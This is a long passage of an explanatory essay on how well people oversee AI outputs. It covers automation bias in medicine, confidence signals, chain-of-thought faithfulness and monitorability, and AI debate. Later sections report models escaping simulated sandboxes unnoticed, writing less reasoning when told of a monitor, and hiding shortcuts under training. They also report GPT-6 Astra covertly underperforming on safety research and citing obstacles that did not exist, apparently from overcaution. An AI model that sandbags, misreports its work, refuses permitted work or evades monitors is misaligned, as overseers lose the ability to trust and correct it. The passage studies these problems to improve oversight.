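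In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, the software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Suppose a clinic gains those 14.4 percentage points whenever it uses the software and loses six whenever it doesn't. Its overall detection rate would fall only if it went without the software in more than about 70 per cent of procedures. This comparison is rough because the two studies involved different patients, and it leaves out whether the doctors became worse at noticing adenomas that the software misses, which matters most for oversight.

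People who rely on a system can also learn its mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified simulated tissue samples with advice that was right on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on one type. They made the same mistake on samples they later classified without advice. The task was artificial and they had only just learned it, so a radiologist with 20 years of practice might be less impressionable. A trainee who has never worked without AI may be more like the participants.

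### How the error rate changes the answer

An experiment with planted errors measures the harm that a system does when it is wrong. To decide whether to use the system, an operator also needs to know how much it helps when it is right, and how often each happens. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *g* the gain in people's accuracy when it is right and *h* the loss when it is wrong, both compared with working alone. The net gain is:

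$$(1-e)\,g-e\,h$$

This is positive as long as:

$$e<\frac{g}{g+h}$$

In Skitka's experiment, students who had the aid got 94.4 per cent right on the 88 events for which it was right, and students without it got 81.6 per cent. On the 12 events for which the aid was wrong, the totals imply scores of 47 per cent with it and 98.6 per cent without it. Students with the aid therefore scored about 13 percentage points higher when it was right and about 52 points lower when it was wrong. At the aid's actual error rate of 12 per cent, they gained five points overall. If it had erred in 1 per cent of cases, they would have gained about 12 points, and if it had erred in 25 per cent, they would have lost about three. The break-even error rate is just under 20 per cent.

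In practice, *h* may rise as errors become rarer and reviewers check less. But even if the aid erred in 1 per cent of cases and the students followed every mistake, they would still gain more than 11 points on average.

Most of the medical trials had no group working without AI, so they can't measure *g* and *h* separately. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists scored 82.3 per cent with right suggestions and 45.5 per cent with wrong ones. If they would have scored 80 per cent alone on the same cases, the suggestions would do more harm than good at any error rate above about 6 per cent. If they would have scored 70 per cent, that threshold would be about 33 per cent. It is likewise unclear whether errors in half of the cases left Qazi's physicians better or worse off than if they had never seen ChatGPT.

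Each error can do a lot of harm even when the average harm is small. If a flawed recommendation lowers physicians' scores by 28 points and a model makes such an error in 2 per cent of cases, physicians score about half a point lower on average than they would with perfect advice. That average obscures the harm to a patient whose doctor accepted the error. A count of right and wrong answers also ignores that some errors are much more dangerous than others.

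With a system that judges better than its reviewers, the more useful comparison is often between the system with a reviewer and the system alone. The result depends on how many mistakes she corrects and how many correct outputs she spoils, and the X-ray experiment allows a rough estimate of both. Its figures imply that radiologists reached the right diagnosis about 50 per cent of the time after inaccurate advice and about 90 per cent of the time after accurate advice. If they behaved in the same way whatever the adviser's error rate, the results would be:

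| Adviser's error rate | Adviser alone | Adviser with a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent (as in the experiment) | 75 per cent right | about 80 per cent right |
| 15 per cent | 85 per cent right | about 84 per cent right |
| 5 per cent | 95 per cent right | about 88 per cent right |
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent right | about 90 per cent right |

The radiologists improve on an adviser that is wrong a quarter of the time, but the same behaviour would make the results of a very accurate one much worse. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to worsen the results of an AI that is better than they are. Radiologists who worked with a very accurate system for months would probably learn to overrule it less often, so the lower rows show a risk rather than a prediction. Eight X-rays also cannot represent a hospital's normal work.

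A strong system's real mistakes may also be harder to recognise than planted ones. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. If a reviewer working alone would have got 43 of those 50 right, careful review could correct most of the errors. If she would have got only ten right, even perfect vigilance would leave 40 errors in place.

A study could instead test reviewers on the system's own errors at their natural rate, but this would take far more cases. If a system errs 1 per cent of the time, 264 cases like those in Qazi's trial would contain only two or three errors.

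## Whether disclosure helps people judge an output

The physicians in the trials by Goh and by Qazi lacked a way to tell good advice from bad. Disclosure might give them one. To find out whether it does, researchers have to count two things separately: how often people accept outputs that are right, and how often they correct outputs that are wrong. Call these shares *A* and *R*, and let *e* be the system's error rate. The share of final decisions that are right is then:

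$$(1-e)\,A+e\,R$$

Suppose that a paragraph of explanation only makes people trust a system more, so that *A* rises from 85 to 90 per cent and *R* falls from 40 to 30 per cent. Accuracy then rises by about four percentage points if the system errs in 5 per cent of cases, but falls by 2.5 points if it errs in half of them, as in some experiments. In both cases the explanation has made people defer more, which the operator could have achieved by telling them to, and hasn't helped them judge the outputs. A disclosure that helps people judge would raise at least one of the two shares without lowering the other.

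### Accuracy figures

The simplest disclosure, that an output came from an AI system, does little to help a reviewer judge it. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors followed inaccurate advice about equally often whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI system.

An accuracy figure is more informative, but it is the same for every output. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* that a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust in it, and that this effect could change once they had seen the model perform. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's accuracy, so knowing the true figure might have led them to follow more of its instructions, both correct and wrong.

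Figures for particular kinds of case are more useful. If a hospital knows that its software does badly on patients with metal implants, it can tell radiologists to take more care with those patients. This works only if someone has measured the difference in performance and the radiologist can recognise which patients it affects.

### Traffic lights for physicians

A confidence signal concerns the individual output, so it can in principle raise both shares. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a June 2026 trial of such a signal by Qazi and colleagues. They asked 72 physicians with AI training to work through six written cases. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases.

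The trial's design partly resembled that of the 2025 trial, but every physician faced the errors and only the treatment group got help with them. That group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers averaged the judgements of three language models from different families to get the rating.

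Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The errors in the 2025 trial had lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points on each flawed case, so the signals might recover roughly half of the loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians.

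The overall score also doesn't show how the signals helped. Red lights may have led physicians to reject wrong recommendations, or green lights may have led them to use right ones they would have ignored. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic lights, because the treatment group saw both. The traffic lights probably helped more. At least half of the recommendations contained errors, so any benchmark figure above 50 per cent overstated their accuracy in this trial.

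### Calibration and its limits

A confidence signal is calibrated if outputs with a stated confidence of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level. Writing *s* for the stated confidence:

$$P(\text{output is right}\mid\text{stated confidence}=s)=s$$

An auditor can test whether stated confidence is accurate by grouping outputs by confidence and checking how many in each group turned out to be correct. Among 400 outputs with a stated confidence of 95 per cent, she should find about 20 errors. If she finds 40, the stated confidence is too high.

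To be useful, a confidence signal has to separate good outputs from bad ones as well as be calibrated. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time and reports 95 per cent confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer learns nothing about where the errors are. Suppose instead that the signal marks 900 of 1,000 outputs green, of which 890 are right, and 100 amber, of which 60 are right. If a reviewer accepts the green outputs and decides the amber cases herself, getting 85 of them right, the number of correct decisions rises from 950 to 975. If the amber cases are hard for her too and she gets only 60 right, the number stays at 950.

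The signal in this example doesn't help with the ten wrong outputs it marks green, and a reviewer who trusts it will check them less carefully than she would without it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested signals that were wrong more generally, in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants followed an overconfident AI too often and an underconfident one too rarely, and they had trouble noticing that the stated confidence was wrong. When the researchers helped them notice, participants misused the AI less but also rejected more of its good advice.

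A signal that works in an experiment may also fail in ordinary use because errors are rarer there. Suppose that a light turns red for 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Red lights per 1,000 recommendations | Red lights that mark a real error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 450 | 89 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 114 | 14 per cent |

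A physician who learned in the first setting that red means wrong would reject a lot of good advice in the second. A hospital therefore has to set the levels using its own cases, and set them again when the model or the patients change.

The three models in Qazi's trial in effect gave a second opinion, which is a problem when the main system judges better than anyone else. Researchers had planted the errors, so other models had a fair chance of recognising them. But a strong model may make mistakes that the other models share, in which case the light will be green, or it may be right about something they have missed, in which case the light will be red. Only outcomes or certified answers can show how often either happens.

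### Reasons that persuade and reasons that people can check

Explanations of a model's output might help someone decide whether to accept it, even though Freiesleben and colleagues showed that they are weak grounds for reversing a decision. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, with 80 people who had to decide whether factual claims were true. Those who read a language model's explanation worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe the explanation when it was wrong. Showing people one explanation for why a claim was true and another for why it was false reduced this problem, but they still did not do significantly better than people with a search engine.

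Later models write better explanations, but in a 2025 experiment with 308 people, explanations still made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even though the extra length did not make it more accurate.

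Professionals can have the same trouble. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. This should have helped expose the bias, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant.

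Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that most explanations don't let a person check the answer, which would account for these failures. A heat map shows which parts of an X-ray influenced a model's diagnosis, but a clinician still has to interpret the X-ray to know whether the diagnosis is right. Sources may have helped in the 2025 experiment because a reader can open them and compare them with the answer.

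*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) supports this account with an experiment on mazes. A simulated AI told people which exit a maze led to. A hard maze takes a long time to solve alone, but a person can quickly follow a highlighted path to check whether it reaches the exit. Highlighting the path made people less likely to accept wrong answers in hard mazes, but made little difference in easy ones, where it saved little effort. People also relied on the AI less blindly when they stood to earn more by being right, so some apparent gullibility is a decision not to spend the effort on checking.

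No such path exists for a prediction, such as whether a loan applicant will repay.

Showing people the model's internal workings may even make review worse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. Those who could see how the model weighted each feature were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra figures distracted participants. A model with billions of weights would not distract people in this way, because nobody could read them all.

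### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, changes how people receive an output, instead of adding information to it, so that they have to think before they accept it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs made people significantly less likely to follow wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

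De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tried a subtler version in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. For tasks such as finding the shortest route through a network, they gave people only part of an explanation and left them to work out the rest. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with a full one.

Most people can do these tasks if they try. On more difficult tasks, a reviewer who has committed to a wrong answer may be harder to persuade with good advice. If the system judges much better than she does, more of their disagreements will be cases where she is wrong and the system is right. Making reviewers think also takes time, most of which is spent on outputs that were right.

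An operator could limit both drawbacks by requiring an independent opinion only where a confidence signal is low. In the earlier example, that means 100 cases instead of 1,000. Similarly, one purpose of the traffic lights in Qazi's 2026 trial was to direct physicians' attention to the doubtful cases. A natural next trial would combine them with a compulsory first opinion.

### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

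Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This looks like a fuller disclosure of reasons than any other, but its value depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer.

The argument in an explanation can be good or bad whether or not it faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. If a model supplies a valid proof that had nothing to do with how it found the answer, a reader can still confirm the answer by checking the proof. But if a model recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode and its explanation mentions only her income, a reviewer could confirm every figure and still miss the reason for the refusal.

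Researchers test for such omissions by changing one thing in the prompt, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues rearranged the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These models are now old, but the method works on any model that a tester can run repeatedly.

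A model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer. It computes each word from many internal numbers, and these can encode a preference for option A that affects the answer without appearing in the text. Training usually rewards right answers and text that people like, and a model can produce both without accurately describing how it reached its answer. Long problems are a partial exception. A model that can't do a whole calculation internally has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, so its text must contain part of the calculation.

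This is why written reasoning can help people oversee AI even though it is incomplete. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, recommended monitoring reasoning alongside other safeguards but warned that the ability to do so might not last.

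### Why stronger models reveal less

The written reasoning of earlier models was informative because they needed to write to solve hard problems and had little control over what they wrote. Models are becoming less dependent on writing and better able to control what they write.

The AI Security Institute tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without showing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

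OpenAI tested how well models can control their reasoning by instructing them to change it in specified ways. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, on reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had described models' poor control as good news, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it. The institute found that recent models still struggle to leave something out consistently when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

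OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. A model can also gain more control over its reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives a score, or through training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Some of the progress that makes a model a better judge than its reviewers therefore also makes its written reasoning less informative to them.

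The institute also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, but it still refused in 64 per cent of runs, which are excluded from the 45 per cent figure. If it made an attempt in all the remaining runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

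Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. Its tests show what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide anything in ordinary use.

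Models may also write differently when they are told who is reading. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it about a monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many of the more serious warnings as its predecessor. It may well behave better, but if the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because there was less of it to check.

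### When training penalises the disclosure

Developers could make written reasoning less faithful by accident. Suppose a developer tries to stop a model from taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem, by penalising it whenever its reasoning mentions one. Before this training, the model takes shortcuts in 30 of 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them. Afterwards, it takes 25 and mentions five. Mentions have fallen by three-quarters but shortcuts by only a sixth, and unmentioned shortcuts have doubled from 10 to 20.

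A model penalised for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and the training rewards both. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would therefore overestimate the improvement. The same could happen if a law required reasons and developers trained their models to write ones that inspectors approve of. It is safer not to reward or penalise the reasoning during training, and to write a separate explanation for the public.

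*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that a monitor may miss misconduct when little besides the AI's written reasoning would reveal it. In such cases, innocent-looking reasoning is worse than none because it gives the monitor a reason to stop looking.

### Worse work without a warning

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without telling its users. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the company's findings. Researchers noticed that the model abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary preliminary steps and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less work, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

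To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code in each pair was technically the same, but its names, comments and documentation presented it either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research and about 16 per cent when it looked like capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

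OpenAI then removed the runs in which the reasoning gave some sign of the problem, one group after another:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those with a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those with any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

A monitor that looked for a stated decision would therefore have missed most of the underperformance. Ethical doubts in the reasoning were a useful but weak clue. They appeared for 7.9 per cent of OpenAI employees' real requests about safety and 2.9 per cent of those about capabilities, and some were presumably harmless or led to an open refusal. An auditor could use them to choose which work to recheck, but they wouldn't show what the model had left undone.

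OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, since many of the tasks involved work such as training models to evade monitors. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger. The company found no evidence in Astra's reasoning that it was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. The reasoning is weak evidence about those motives, because the same investigation found that Astra often didn't write down its decision to do less.

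Astra blamed a stalled project on an obstacle that didn't exist, so its explanation would have misled a user who read it. One team discovered this by giving the task, which had been stuck for days, to another model that quickly made progress. The team didn't need access to Astra's reasoning to make this comparison, but it did need another model that could do the task. When one system is better than all the alternatives, its poor work may look like the best that anyone can do.

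### What a reviewer can use and what an auditor can use

A reviewer usually has a few minutes to judge a single output. The most useful disclosures help her decide where to look, as a tested confidence signal can, or give her something she can check in that time, such as a source or a calculation. A long chain of thought is of very little use to her because, even if she reads all of it, she can't rerun the system to see whether the text reflects how it reached the output.

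An auditor can rerun the system and compare thousands of outputs. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A model's written reasoning can help with all three, but suspicious reasoning is much stronger evidence of misconduct than innocent reasoning is of good conduct. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's runs involve misconduct, and suspicious reasoning appears in 60 per cent of those runs and 1 per cent of the others. If the reasoning in a run looks innocent, the chance of misconduct falls from 2 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If suspicious reasoning appears in only 20 per cent of the runs with misconduct, innocent reasoning is hardly informative, since it lowers the chance only to 1.6 per cent.

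A model's internals are also more useful to auditors than to reviewers. OpenAI is investigating tools that read a model's internal activity directly, partly because written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Such tools need testing on known cases of misconduct, just as confidence signals need testing against outcomes.

Some disclosures make reviewers trust outputs more without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. An operator can identify these by planting errors and showing the disclosure to only half of its reviewers. A disclosure fails this test if, for example, it raises acceptance from 80 to 90 per cent for right outputs and from 50 to 60 per cent for wrong ones. Fluent reasons that nobody can check would probably fail, as would a single accuracy figure for all cases. Asking reviewers which disclosures they find helpful is a poor substitute for this test. In the experiment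 by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong suggestions.

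## Whether people can judge between the arguments of stronger systems

People who can't test an output can still listen to arguments about it. Courts rely on this when a jury has to settle a technical question. Each side calls an expert who has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Some AI researchers hope that two AI systems arguing against each other could help a less capable person in the same way. In experiments, people have often judged better after hearing two opposing systems than after hearing one system that was wrong half the time. It is much less clear whether they do better than someone who copies a good system's answers.

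### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Each system tries to win, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. In most later experiments, researchers have assigned the systems opposing answers, exactly one of which is right.

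*AI safety via debate* gives the example of a traveller deciding where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller can settle that point without comparing everything else about the two places. If Bob had been her only adviser, she might have booked Bali without thinking about her passport.

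An opponent could also have helped the 87-year-old woman with swollen feet by telling her doctor that diltiazem can cause swelling. The doctor could have confirmed this in a reference book.

Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is easiest to see in arithmetic. Suppose a system says there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one of them is false, and the opponent picks that half and repeats the process. After about 20 halvings, the systems disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

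Arguments about a patient or a benefit claim rarely divide neatly into steps. A false argument may be so complicated that the honest system can tell it is wrong but can't identify the faulty step.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user deciding whether to accept a language model's answer is in a similar position to the judge in a consultancy. They add that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

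In ordinary use, however, a model argues for an answer it has chosen itself, and a good model's answers are mostly right. Researchers call this version open consultancy. Someone who always believes a consultant with an assigned answer will be right 50 per cent of the time. A method can therefore easily beat consultancy with assigned answers and still do much worse than always believing a system that is right 95 per cent of the time.

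Experiments from 2022 to 2024 had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about long stories. Later debates worked better when the debaters could quote from a story the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84 per cent of the time after human debates and 74 per cent after human consultancy, but 78 per cent after AI debates and 80 per cent after AI consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that AI debates made judges more accurate than consultancy did, and their confidence better calibrated. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when AI judges saw the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently work better than having the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier gains may therefore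 have come from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they lacked.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgements from five versions of an experiment on scientific and technical topics that few participants knew well. Participants chose between two statements, said how confident they were, then chose again after reading or hearing arguments.

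One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds. The copy defending the true statement cited Concorde, and its opponent replied that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist.

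| Procedure | Number judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3 per cent | 57.6 per cent |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 per cent | 48.8 per cent |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6 per cent | 58.4 per cent |
| Debate, with three votes weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8 per cent | 65.3 per cent |

Debate moved people towards the truth. Of the 92 participants, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only four did the reverse. If 23 people had switched at random, 13 or 14 would have moved to the right statement, because more people had started out wrong. In the consultancy group, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. The group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

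But 57.6 per cent is close to chance when there are only two options. It amounts to 53 right choices out of 92, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 11. More than half of the gain only brought participants up to 50 per cent. Their final score was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but a gap of that size between such small groups can easily arise by chance.

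Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak. The 89 people who answered a different question after the debate scored 58.4 per cent, which was not significantly better than chance. They had also answered a different question beforehand, so the increase from 50.6 per cent doesn't measure how many changed their minds.

The highest score came from combining judges' votes after the experiment. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate in threes and gave more weight to the votes of those who were more confident. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before people talked to each other about a debate they had read and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

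Voting can't improve weak judgements very quickly. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability:

$$p^2(3-2p)$$

If three judges are each right 57.6 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 61 per cent of the time. It would take about 70 such judges to reach 90 per cent. In practice, it would probably take more, since judges who read the same misleading argument tend to make the same mistake.

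A small advantage over chance could be more useful in training, the main purpose for which Irving and colleagues proposed debate, because a developer can average thousands of verdicts while a claimant gets only one. However, averaging doesn't remove mistakes that judges make consistently, and training may teach debaters to exploit them. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with debates judged by a weaker AI raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

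In Carro and colleagues' own experiments, the results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. All three models are now well behind the best.

Working alone before the debates, five commercial models that served as AI judges picked the right statement in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. A participant who had deferred to the least accurate of them on every question would have scored about 27 percentage points higher than the people who read a debate, and about 20 points higher than the groups with weighted votes. Carro and colleagues did not report how often Opus 4.5 would have been right, but they chose it as the debater because it outperformed the judges on standard tests.

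### Judges with strong beliefs

Debate may be more useful to people who already have firm opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims, such as that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o, now a very old model, played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources.

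Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy. The final score was 15 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy for people with mainstream views and five points higher for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could be due to chance. The published version by Rahman and colleagues adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points.

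Only 49 per cent of judges who started with the right answer kept it when the consultant argued against it. Of those who started with the wrong answer, 75 per cent changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one.

From these results, we can estimate how people would do with a consultant who is usually right. Judges ended up with the right answer in about 84 per cent of sessions with a correct consultant and 37 per cent of those with a wrong one. If they behaved in the same way whatever the consultant's record, the results would be:

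| How often the consultant is right | Judge who listens and then decides | Judge who copies the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 61 per cent right | 50 per cent right |
| 70 per cent | 70 per cent right | 70 per cent right |
| 90 per cent | 79 per cent right | 90 per cent right |
| 95 per cent | 82 per cent right | 95 per cent right |

Judges in the debates were right 70 per cent of the time. This figure wouldn't depend on how often the system is right, because one of the two debaters always argues for the right answer. So debate is better for these judges than a consultant that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. With a more accurate consultant, they would do better to hear it alone, and better still to copy its answers. People would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it had a good record, which would bring the middle column closer to the right-hand one.

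The best reply in favour of debate is that a system with a good record can become unreliable. If it begins to deceive its users, someone who simply adopts its answers will accept every false one, while someone who also hears a capable opponent may notice the deception. This protection has a serious drawback, however, if the judge overrules an honest system in 30 per cent of cases.

### Answering what one knows and copying the rest

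Even when people with an AI system do better than either alone, they may not have learned to judge its arguments. Recchia and colleagues suspected this was true of the 2022 experiment they re-examined. They found that fewer messages were linked to right answers only on factual questions, not on questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. This fits their suspicion, because people could not have known the answers about the stories in advance.

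One experiment with GPT-3.5 included a very short form of debate, in which some participants read one argument for each answer. Even these participants did no better than the model alone, so the opposing arguments at best reduced how much people worsened the model's results.

In a longer study, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer. Those with the suggestions got 73 per cent right, compared with 74 per cent for those without. GPT-4's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have scored slightly higher by copying them.

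After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when these were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. But some participants took a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One found nothing that "specifically disputed" a wrong answer and concluded that the AI must be right.

An opponent should help with this problem by finding the contrary evidence that the judge missed. In this study, however, GPT-4 had to suggest ways to check its own answers. Experts reviewed its suggestions for the questions it had got wrong and thought that only 39 per cent were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

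GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now very old, so these scores are poor evidence of how people would do with current systems. A more accurate system would make copying its answers harder to beat, though a better assistant might also make errors easier to find. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

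A critic can help only if it recognises errors that the judge would miss. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. One AI model proposed a solution, and a critic, which was free to agree or disagree, gave its verdict and reasons. A weaker AI model then judged whether the solution was right.

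The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the same judge heard only from the proposer. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no significant difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong ones.

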